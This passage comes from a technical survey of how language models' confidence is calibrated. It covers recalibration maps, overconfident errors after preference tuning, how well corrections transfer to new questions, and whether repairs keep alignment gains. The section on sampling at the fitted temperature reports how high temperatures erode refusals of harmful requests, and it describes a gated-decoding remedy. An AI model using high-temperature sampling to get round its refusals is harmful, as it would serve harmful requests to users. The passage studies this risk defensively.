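| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.74 | 30 |
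| Always 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.2475 | 0.5 | 18 |

Recalibration turns every 0.9 into 0.55 and brings the ECE to zero. It lowers the Brier score by 0.1225, about twice as much as for the model with two levels of confidence. A large improvement from recalibration therefore shows only that the scale was badly wrong, and the corrected confidence may still be useless for deciding which answers to check.

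Platt scaling can move two nearly equal confidences far apart if answers at the higher one are right more often. For example, confidences of 0.98 and 0.999 are 3.9 and 6.9 on the log-odds scale. But if the model states "100 percent" for both answers, any map will give them the same recalibrated confidence.

### Errors that come back

Huang and colleagues tested whether confident errors arise by chance during sampling. They took 1,000 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above from the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and drew ten new answers to each question. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, 68.4 percent of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's persisted, with the model naming the same wrong person or place again. The right answer appeared in only about 6 to 7 percent of the new samples. For Mistral-7B, 44 percent of the errors still persisted at a temperature of 1, and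 for Qwen3-8B, 50 percent did. A method that estimates confidence from agreement between samples will therefore assign high confidence to such errors.

Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models and 0.51 for tuned ones, which would be an almost complete loss of information, but they do not say which questions they used. In a separate test on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95, the AUROC of agreement was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B.

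The figure of 0.51 may come from a similar selection. If so, it is weak evidence about the tuned models' answers as a whole, because selecting only confident answers removes most of the variation that agreement could measure.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the same problem without selecting answers by confidence. Liu sampled ten answers from a tuned model for each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. For 40 percent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Agreement among the answers is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5 by definition. The entropy of the token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.603 on them.

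Tuning clearly contributed, since the pretrained Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 1 percent of the questions and the tuned version did so for 28.5 percent. The effect depends heavily on how developers train the model, because the figure for Tülu 3 was only 0.5 percent. Yet Tülu 3 made 852 confident errors in Huang and colleagues' tests, so a model can have overconfident token probabilities on one set of questions and still vary its answers on another.

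Liu's results don't show that tuning destroyed a working signal. Over all 790 questions, even token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.72 on school mathematics. Models may have already learned many of these misconceptions in pretraining.

### What the token probabilities still show

Huang and colleagues' main results allow a check of this separation on all 22,267 of their questions, using only whether an answer's confidence is at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, 61 percent of the right answers and 13 percent of the wrong ones reach that level, so this crude signal has an AUROC of (1 + 0.61 − 0.13)/2 = 0.74. The same calculation works for the other tuned models.

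| Tuned model | Right, at 0.95 or above | Right, below 0.95 | AUROC of the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 31% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 22% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 31% | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89% | 34% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 22% | 0.77 |

The full token probability should do at least as well, unless it ranks answers worse than chance on either side of the threshold. The paper's separate counts for each data set conflict with these figures, but they imply even better separation. The models' confidence was still informative but badly scaled, with an ECE between 0.26 and 0.40. A fitted curve can correct this kind of error.

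The counts can't show whether the pretrained models separated right answers from wrong ones even better. Pretrained models rarely reach a confidence of 0.95, so this threshold reveals little about how they rank the rest of their answers.

Right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart among the most confident answers. In the test with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the token probability had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Both are well above the figures for agreement, but the practical gain is small. When Huang and colleagues took all answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above and discarded the least confident fifth, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 77.7 percent for Mistral-7B and from 73.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen3-8B. A perfect signal would have raised it to 93 and 92 percent.

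The hidden states appear to keep more of the distinction between right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate 2,000 right from 2,000 wrong confident answers. At the deepest layer they tested, the probes' AUROC was 0.809 for Mistral-7B before DPO and 0.804 after ten passes. Mistral-7B made fewer than 2,000 confident errors before DPO, so at least some of the wrong answers must have come from another model or another stage of training.

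Another of their comparisons, again limited to confident answers, suggests that DPO weakens the signals in the output. The AUROC fell from 0.612 to 0.564 for token probability and from 0.535 to 0.508 for agreement. Tuning also changes which answers reach 0.95, so part of this drop may come from the selection. If the drop is real, DPO made the model's output less informative about its errors but left the information inside the model.

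### Recalibrated scores near the base rate

In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality. A rating counted as right if it was close enough to the human rating, for example within 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 0.533 to 0.031, averaged over nine data sets. But the corrected scores tended to bunch near the base rate, which they call "resolution collapse". They attribute this to the recalibration maps and prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking.

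Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking too. If it moves every confidence close to the base rate, the original confidence must have been a weak predictor of correctness. Platt scaling also gives better Brier scores, with 0.157 for GPT-5-mini against 0.249 for temperature scaling. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling probably moved nearly every confidence to about 0.5. That would make the confidences as uniform as after Platt scaling, but close to 0.5 instead of the base rate.

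These figures also give a rough upper limit on the resolution. For a base rate $\bar o$, the uncertainty term $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ equals $0.25-(0.5-\bar o)^2$. If every confidence was about 0.5 after temperature scaling, the remaining ECE of 0.256 is the average distance between 0.5 and the base rate, so uncertainty was at most 0.25 − 0.256² = 0.184. Subtracting the Brier score of 0.157 after Platt scaling gives a resolution of at most about 0.03, half the resolution in the 100-answer example.

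Wang and colleagues also show that uninformative confidence scores can distort research results. They used GPT-5-nano to classify sentences from the US central bank's minutes and estimated how the bank's stance changed with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. When they kept only sentences with a stated confidence above 90, the slope fell to 0.026, even though this filter should have improved the estimate.

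Wang and colleagues attribute this to miscalibration. But the filter uses only the order of the confidences, so it would select the same sentences after Platt scaling if the threshold were adjusted to match. The problem was that the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, although a single regression on 37 documents is weak evidence.

### Good ranking with a poor Brier score

Some current models have the opposite problem. They can separate right answers from wrong ones, but their probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. OpenAI's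 GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did not score significantly better than that. Yet their AUROCs were 0.737 and 0.752, so they were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

Platt scaling brought the models' calibration close to that of a model trained specifically for the task, without changing their AUROC. Their problem was therefore mostly the scale of their probabilities. These were generally too low, however, whereas preference tuning usually causes overconfidence. As a rough guide to the possible improvement in Brier score, a calibrated forecaster with an AUROC of 0.75 would score about 0.20 if the log-odds of true and false hypotheses followed two bell curves of equal width.

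In the same study, Igoe and colleagues retrained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 96,000 cases with known outcomes, using proper scoring rules. The version with the highest AUROC reached 0.820, with a Brier score of 0.177. No increasing map could have raised the AUROC of GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5 to 0.820.

### Similar calibration, different information

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) recalibrated three confidence signals and compared them on factual and mathematical questions, using five Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. Over all the test questions, the ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for a hidden-state probe and 0.043 for agreement among ten samples. These differences could be due to chance. The table covers the 842 questions for which all three signals were available.

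| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Agreement had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), but it had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence. A developer who chose by ECE would have picked the least informative signal. The models stated their confidence using one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". After recalibration, this confidence never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type. In a separate format, the models gave a number from 0 to 100, and they answered 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases.

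The twofold difference may be an underestimate. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each combination of model and question type separately, so differences in difficulty between the combinations added some resolution to every signal. Removing this shared part would raise the ratio.

Agreement did much better in Ghosh and colleagues' tests than in Huang and colleagues', probably because Ghosh and colleagues included answers at every level of confidence. They had also planned to compare a pretrained model with its tuned version, but could not because the pretrained model used essentially two confidence labels. So their results do not show whether tuning made the stated confidence uninformative.

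### Telling the two kinds of damage apart

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning distorts the scale of the model's confidence when confidence is measured from token probabilities across the full range of answers. Confidence more often lacks the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model states it using a few round numbers, when nearly all the model's samples agree, or when only the most confident answers matter. None of these studies included the comparison needed to determine which problem a given model has.

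For that comparison, the developer tests the pretrained and tuned models on the same questions and reads their confidence in the same way. The developer fits a recalibration map for each model on half of the marked answers, then measures AUROC and the Brier score on the other half. The two models will differ in accuracy, so the developer should divide each model's resolution by its uncertainty before comparing the two. This ratio is 0.06/0.2475 = 0.24 for the 100-answer example and zero for the model that always reports 0.9. If the tuned model matches the pretrained one on both AUROC and this ratio, tuning damaged only the scale of the confidence. If it scores lower on both, tuning removed some of the information the confidence carried about which answers are right.

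The developer can then test whether that information survives elsewhere in the model by adding a second signal to the correction and scoring it on new answers. Any improvement in the Brier score over the best map of the original confidence is a lower bound on the term with $C-Q$. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, perfect recalibration would have lowered the Brier score of stated confidence only from 0.1713 to about 0.170, while agreement scored 0.1465. Information missing from the stated confidence therefore accounted for at least 0.023 of the score, more than ten times the possible gain from further recalibration.

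## Whether a correction holds on new questions

Most of the good results for recalibration come from tests that split one set of questions in two, fit the map on one part and score it on the other. In use, a map fitted on school science may have to correct a model's confidence in its answers about tax law, and the fit doesn't guarantee that the map will work there.

### One confidence, two accuracies

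Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to many of its answers about history and law, and 85 percent of these history answers and 55 percent of these law answers are right. A developer who fits a map on equal numbers of both will replace 0.9 with 0.70. The map is calibrated on new questions with the same mix, but its confidence is 0.15 too high for a lawyer who asks only about law and 0.15 too low for a historian who asks only about history. If law makes up 80 percent of the questions, 61 percent of the answers are right and the map's confidence is 0.09 too high.

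More generally, let $w_j(p)$ be the share of answers at confidence $p$ that come from subject $j$, and $a_j(p)$ the accuracy of those answers. A map fitted on the whole set estimates

$$P(\text{right}\mid p)=\sum_j w_j(p)\,a_j(p).$$

If only the mix of subjects changes, the developer can give more weight to existing labelled questions from the subjects that users ask about most. If accuracy within a subject changes, the developer needs new labelled questions.

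When the difficulty of the questions changes, the correction sometimes needs only a small repair. Suppose the new questions are harder, but the spread of confidence among right answers is the same as before, and so is the spread among wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of being right then change by the same factor at every confidence. If overall accuracy falls from 80 to 50 percent, the overall odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the odds at every confidence fall to a quarter of their old value. At a corrected confidence of 0.9, the odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, which is a confidence of 0.69. In Platt scaling, this changes only the intercept, so the developer needs just enough labels to estimate the new accuracy.

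### From one test to another

In their 2025 study, Xiao and colleagues also tested their fitted temperatures and fine-tuned models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions from outside the training data, which was a modest change of questions.

| ECE on ARC-Challenge | Unrepaired | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
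| OLMo 2 7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The fitted temperature helped all four models. It did about as well as fine-tuning on Llama and better on Vicuna, but much worse on the other two. Class-wise ECE had been lower with temperature scaling on matched questions, but here it was lower with fine-tuning on three models and nearly equal on Vicuna. This is some evidence that fine-tuning carries over to new questions better than a single temperature does, at least when the format is the same.

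Jin and colleagues tested a larger difference between fitting and test data. They fitted the temperature on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and written responses, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. They also trained the two retraining methods on Alpaca. The matched-temperature column repeats the earlier result for comparison.

| ECE on multiple choice | Unrepaired | Temperature, matched | Temperature, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
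|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

Llama and Vicuna did worse with the Alpaca temperature than with no correction. On OLMo, the Alpaca temperature worked almost as well as the matched one, but on Mistral it removed only a small part of the error. The failures are probably because most tokens in a written response reflect choices of wording, and the temperature that best fits those tokens may not suit the choice between options A and B.

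CALM had the lowest ECE on three of the four models, which gives some support to the argument that retraining can produce a correction that holds better on new questions. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 60 to 52 percent, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs. Fine-tuning did not carry over well to new questions and tripled Vicuna's error.

In a further test, Jin and colleagues trained models on one set of short factual questions, PopQA, and tested them on another, TriviaQA, measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Fine-tuning raised the calibration error of three of the four models, even when they chose its settings separately for each model. CALM lowered the error of three models and hardly changed that of the fourth. They did not include temperature scaling in this comparison.

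### Easy and hard mathematics

Ma and colleagues fitted each map on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or on a harder set (GSMHard), then applied it to another data set or another model without refitting. The confidence is again the average token probability of the final answer. They label the last column "Platt", but for this signal the map is temperature scaling.

| Map fitted on | Applied to | Raw ECE | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
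|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
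| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

Within one model, maps from the easy set helped on the hard set, while maps from the hard set usually did damage on the easy one. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose the raw confidence is always 1. The map can then only return the accuracy $a_s$ on the questions used for fitting. On new questions with accuracy $a_t$, the error goes from $1-a_t$ to $|a_s-a_t|$. If the fitting questions were easier, the error always shrinks. If they were harder, it shrinks only when

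$$a_s>2a_t-1.$$

Llama 3.1 8B answered 82 percent of GSM8K questions correctly. A map fitted on harder questions would improve its calibration on GSM8K only if the model got more than 65 percent of the harder questions right, and it got 35 percent. Qwen3-4B would have needed 88 percent and got 70. The errors after isotonic regression are fairly close to the differences in accuracy between GSM8K and the harder questions, 0.47 for Llama and 0.24 for Qwen.

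The transfers between models show how misleading a lower ECE can be. On GSM8K, Qwen needed a temperature of 3.90 and Llama 1.82. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE was 0.824, equal to its accuracy, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero on problems that it mostly solved. The temperature presumably spread the probability over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The same effect probably explains the apparent improvement on GSMHard, where ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.304. The temperature seems to have replaced extreme overconfidence with underconfidence, and ECE does not distinguish the two.

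### Forecasts that are too cautious

Even the direction of the error depends on the kind of question. Tuned models are usually overconfident about facts, but forecasts of future events are often too close to 0.5. Igoe and colleagues found that the probabilities GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave to biological hypotheses were generally too low.

According to *AIA Forecaster*, a language model may give 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.85, or 0.95 to an outcome that is already certain, because something unexpected might happen. The system's developers suspect that RLHF causes this hedging, but their results leave room for doubt. Predictions by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, also scored best when pushed away from 0.5. The best slope on the log-odds was 1.72 for the superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. Averaging may explain part of the effect,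 since an average of forecasts based on different information tends to be too close to 0.5.

The developers also tested corrections fitted on different questions, from an older benchmark. Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement in the Brier score, while isotonic regression kept only about a seventh. Isotonic regression fits a more flexible curve, which can more easily match details peculiar to one set of questions. The fixed slope of √3 did better than either transferred correction.

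But that fixed slope slightly worsened the forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which came from a system built on GPT-5.1, even though the questions were again from ForecastBench. The paper describes the input as an ensemble average, but the input scored 0.1517 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417, so the researchers must have applied the correction to single runs. Averaging pulls forecasts towards 50%, and single runs lack that effect, which may be why pushing them away from 50% did not help. Multiplying every forecast by the same constant below 1 improved the score slightly, to 0.1498, which suggests that the forecasts were too high rather than too close to 50%.

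### Corrections that depend on the question

A correction for a language model can depend on the question, much as weather corrections depend on the place and lead time. In the example of history and law, separate maps would turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.85 for history and 0.55 for law. On an equal mix of the two, this lowers the Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225 compared with the shared value of 0.70, a gain that no map using only the confidence can make.

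*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that sets a temperature for each token. The network takes as input the model's last hidden state, which carries information about the question and the answer so far. The temperature rescales all the logits at a position by the same factor, so the most likely token stays the same.

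Xie and colleagues fitted this network on instructions with responses from GPT-4, without using questions from the tests. Let $q_i$ be the corrected probability of token $i$, $y$ the token that actually comes next, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The loss for one position is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}-(1-\alpha)\log q_y & \text{if the model's top token is right,}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_i\log q_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

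When the top token is right, the loss falls as its probability rises. When it is wrong, the loss falls as probability is spread more evenly over the vocabulary. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two cases. Suppose the top token is right with probability $c$ in a given kind of context, and that the network could produce any distribution. With $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is lowest when the top token's probability is almost exactly $c$. With $\alpha=0.6$, a true chance of 0.5 would produce a confidence of only 0.4.

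| ECE | Raw | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
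| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The adaptive temperature had the lowest ECE of the three in every row, often by a wide margin. On MMLU, it also lowered the Brier score of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.313 to 0.227. The model was right on 47 percent of the questions, so a constant forecast of that base rate would have scored 0.249, which is better than the model's confidence scored before the correction but worse than it scored afterwards.

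The other results are weaker. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same model's Brier score after correction was still 0.264, worse than the 0.218 it would have received by always predicting the base rate. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, a single temperature gave a better Brier score than the adaptive one (0.185 against 0.200). Their ECEs were nearly equal, so the adaptive version probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

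The loss mattered as much as the adaptive temperatures. With the ordinary logarithmic score, the same network lowered the ECE on MMLU only to 0.226, compared with 0.125 for Xie and colleagues' loss at $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 lowered the ECE further, to 0.113, but made the results on TriviaQA worse. Xie and colleagues thus looked at the test benchmarks when they chose $\alpha$, so the transfer is somewhat less independent than the separate fitting data suggest.

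Thermometer, a method that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a coarser adjustment. It trains a small network on labelled questions from many tasks, then uses unlabelled examples from a new task to predict a temperature for that task. Every question in the task gets the same temperature, so the method adjusts for differences between tasks but not for differences between questions in the same task.

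### Local maps and shared offsets

Another approach is to sort questions into groups and fit an ordinary map for each. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, did this for program repair, security fixes and changes requested by code reviewers. They grouped the samples by their embeddings (numerical summaries that place similar texts close together) and used a separate Platt map for each group. Across 14 models, these local maps worked better than a single one, especially for the reviewers' requests.

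Lin and colleagues also changed the confidence score. Most tokens in a code revision are routine, but one wrong token can break the program. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average is still 0.987. The lowest token probability, 0.3 in this example, was the best of the five scores they compared.

Fitting a separate correction for each group of questions takes more labels. In Khan and Misri's tests, Platt scaling needed about 20 labels per group, so 50 groups would need about 1,000. A weather service also knows which station a forecast is for, whereas a developer has to infer which group a question belongs to, and a new question may not fit any existing group.

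The shared map with source offsets in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* is a middle course. For nine sources it takes 11 parameters, while separate Platt maps would take 18. A developer can save more labels by shrinking each offset towards zero when its source has little data, for example by multiplying it by

$$\frac{n}{n+k},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled questions from the source and $k$ is a constant. With $k=20$, a source with 5 labels keeps a fifth of its apparent offset, and one with 180 labels keeps nine tenths. This hierarchical form of Platt scaling relies on the shared map where labels are scarce and on local evidence where they are plentiful. The shift in odds from a change in difficulty is exactly the kind of error that such an offset can correct.

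### An archive for changing models

The closest counterpart to the weather services' reforecasts is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which the developer runs through every new version of the language model before release. The answer key to a multiple-choice test or a mathematics problem stays valid for every version. Each version words its free-text answers differently, so they need new marking, although a program can often do this.

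Ma and colleagues' transfers between Llama and Qwen show why refitting matters. Successive versions of one model are probably more alike than these two, so an old map may do less harm after a small update. But developers also change the training method between versions, which can change how confidence relates to accuracy. Outside users of a commercial model may not know when it has changed.

A language model can also memorise the archive if its training data included the questions and their answers. It will then be right more often on the archive than on new questions, and the fitted map will give new answers probabilities that are too high. The problem is clearest with forecasting questions, where each new model makes part of the archive unusable because its training data may include the outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* therefore tested only on questions published after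 the release of the model it fine-tuned.

Replacement questions are slow to produce outcomes. The AIA Forecaster study drew 250 open questions a night from a prediction market between 15 and 21 August 2025. By 26 August, only 64 of the markets had closed with an outcome. A weather service would by then have had outcomes for all the next-day forecasts it made that week.

An archive must also resemble what users ask. Ma and colleagues advise matching both the model and the difficulty of the questions. A developer can estimate the mix of subjects from unlabelled user questions and weight the archive accordingly, but checking accuracy within each subject requires labels. If about 70 percent of a model's answers are right, 84 randomly chosen labelled answers give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice a large overall failure. Checking each of MMLU's 57 subjects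 with the same precision would require nearly 4,800 labels.

A program can check the answers in mathematics and much of coding, so a developer could refit the correction there almost as often as a weather service does. The outcome of legal or medical advice, however, may take months to appear, and often nobody records it.

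## Whether the repair keeps the gains of alignment

Developers tune models on preferences to make them more helpful and to have them refuse harmful requests. Whether a calibration repair endangers these gains depends on how the developer uses the corrected confidence. The developer can print it beside an unchanged answer, generate the text with the fitted temperature, or work the confidence into the wording of the answer. Retraining carries a wider risk because it changes the model for every request.

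### A number beside the answer

If the developer changes only the reported number, the model writes the same words and refuses the same requests as before, whether the number comes from a recalibration map, a probe or repeated answers.

People who read the number may still behave differently. In an experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing users how uncertain the model was about individual relations within an answer led them to do less of their own checking, such as internet searches.

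### Sampling at the fitted temperature

A developer could also generate text at the temperature fitted for calibration. Greedy decoding would produce the same text as before, because it always picks the most likely token and the temperature doesn't change which token that is. Random sampling, though, would pick less likely tokens more often.

The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how this affects alignment. If each answer is a single token, dividing the logits by $T$ changes the ratio between two answers to

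$$\frac{\pi_T(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_T(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta T}\right).$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the reward's influence by $T$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse a harmful request or to comply, and the reward for refusing is higher by $5\beta$. The tuned model then complies 0.7 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2.5, which Kadavath and colleagues used to repair their RLHF model's calibration, it complies 12 percent of the time. In the special case where a temperature repairs calibration perfectly, sampling at that temperature restores the starting model's probabilities and so cancels the tuning.

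Real models lose refusals too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tuned models on 2,650 prompts at a temperature of 2, well within the range that Ma and colleagues fitted for calibration. On average, 91.9 percent of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding still got a coherent refusal. Incoherent text also counted as a lost refusal, so the rest were not all harmful answers. But when Howard and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt, 14.5 to 38 percent of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

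Their remedy generates the start of the response greedily. If that start reads like a refusal, the user gets the greedy response. Otherwise the system discards the start and samples a response at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3 percent.

Lower temperatures seem less dangerous. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts and had a judge model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label varied between repeated runs for 5 to 12 percent of the prompts at temperature 0 and for 12 to 24 percent at temperature 1. Full compliance was nevertheless rarest at temperature 1, perhaps because the text was less coherent.

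A developer can avoid the problem by generating text at the usual temperature and using the fitted one only to calculate the reported confidence.

### Writing the confidence into the answer

Many users never see a probability, but they notice whether an answer says "probably" or "clearly". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a way to put a corrected confidence into words without retraining the model. For example, if 18 of 20 sampled answers agree, the confidence is a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters 18 and 2 and a mean of 0.9. If Platt scaling lowers the mean to 0.7, the parameters become 14 and 6.

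The method then chooses wording from a list of hedging expressions. To build the list, the researchers had a language model insert each expression into statements that nobody could verify, and three other models rated how confident the resulting statements sounded. These ratings give each expression its own beta distribution. The method picks the five expressions whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and an editor model uses them to rewrite the answer.

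When the confidence came from agreement among samples, rewriting lowered the calibration error of the wording by 45 to 59 percent on three benchmarks. The researchers also checked automatically that the rewritten answers kept their content. But the same three models that rated the expressions stood in for human readers, so the study does not show whether users would like the new wording. An editor model could also soften a refusal or a safety warning, and a check on quiz answers would not detect this.

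Other researchers train the model itself to express uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds hedges to a model's answers according to how consistent its samples are, then fine-tunes the model on the result. This is meant to change how the model expresses its answers without changing how often it gives each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state numerical confidences without reducing its task accuracy. A second model then turns the confidences into hedges, so a developer can adapt the style to different readers without repeating the training.

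Both methods mainly match the wording to how consistent the samples are, so they would not hedge the many confident errors that recurred when Huang and colleagues resampled them.

### Whether raters rewarded the overconfidence

Hedges can make an answer less appealing even when they help the reader. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also lowered users' confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it.

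*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its 210 participants read messages from a model that was following another player's instructions to place puzzle pieces. When the researchers used the true outcomes to decide which messages to hedge, the hedged messages seemed less confident and less likely to be correct, but they helped participants tell right placements from wrong ones. When the researchers instead placed about as many hedges using the model's own entropy, a weak sign of error, participants did not benefit in the same way. Hedges based on uninformative confidence estimates may therefore make answers less appealing without helping anyone.

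*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research which found that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers. If the people who compare answers for preference tuning react the same way, tuning rewards a confident tone, and some of the apparent gain from alignment is overconfidence. Reward models favor high confidence scores, which is some evidence for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention that RLHF also leads models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

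Raters' preferences can explain only the overconfidence that raters can see. Raters read the text and not the token probabilities, so they cannot have directly rewarded a probability of 0.97 over one of 0.75, and correcting that probability does not remove anything they asked for.

People do not dislike all hedging, either. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges preferred the method's hedged wording to that of the strongest competing method in 96 percent of comparisons on average. But they were judging how good the hedging was, not whether an answer should be hedged at all. A better test would show raters the same answers with and without calibrated hedges, and report the results separately for right and wrong answers. If raters preferred the unhedged version even when the answer was wrong, a drop in win rate after a repair would not necessarily be a loss.

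### Win rates after retraining

Xiao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions had made their four models worse at open-ended requests. They used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a GPT-4 model picks the better of two responses. The first column of the table compares each fine-tuned model with its original version, and the other columns compare it with a GPT-4 model.

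| Win rate (%) | Against original | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Arena-Hard, before | Arena-Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 51.7 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 46.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.5 | 24.2 | 22.9 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 18.3 |

Against the GPT-4 models, no win rate changed by more than 1.3 points, although Vicuna's were already so low that they could hardly fall. The direct comparisons varied more, but they used AlpacaEval's 805 requests, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the small losses of Vicuna and Mistral could be due to chance.

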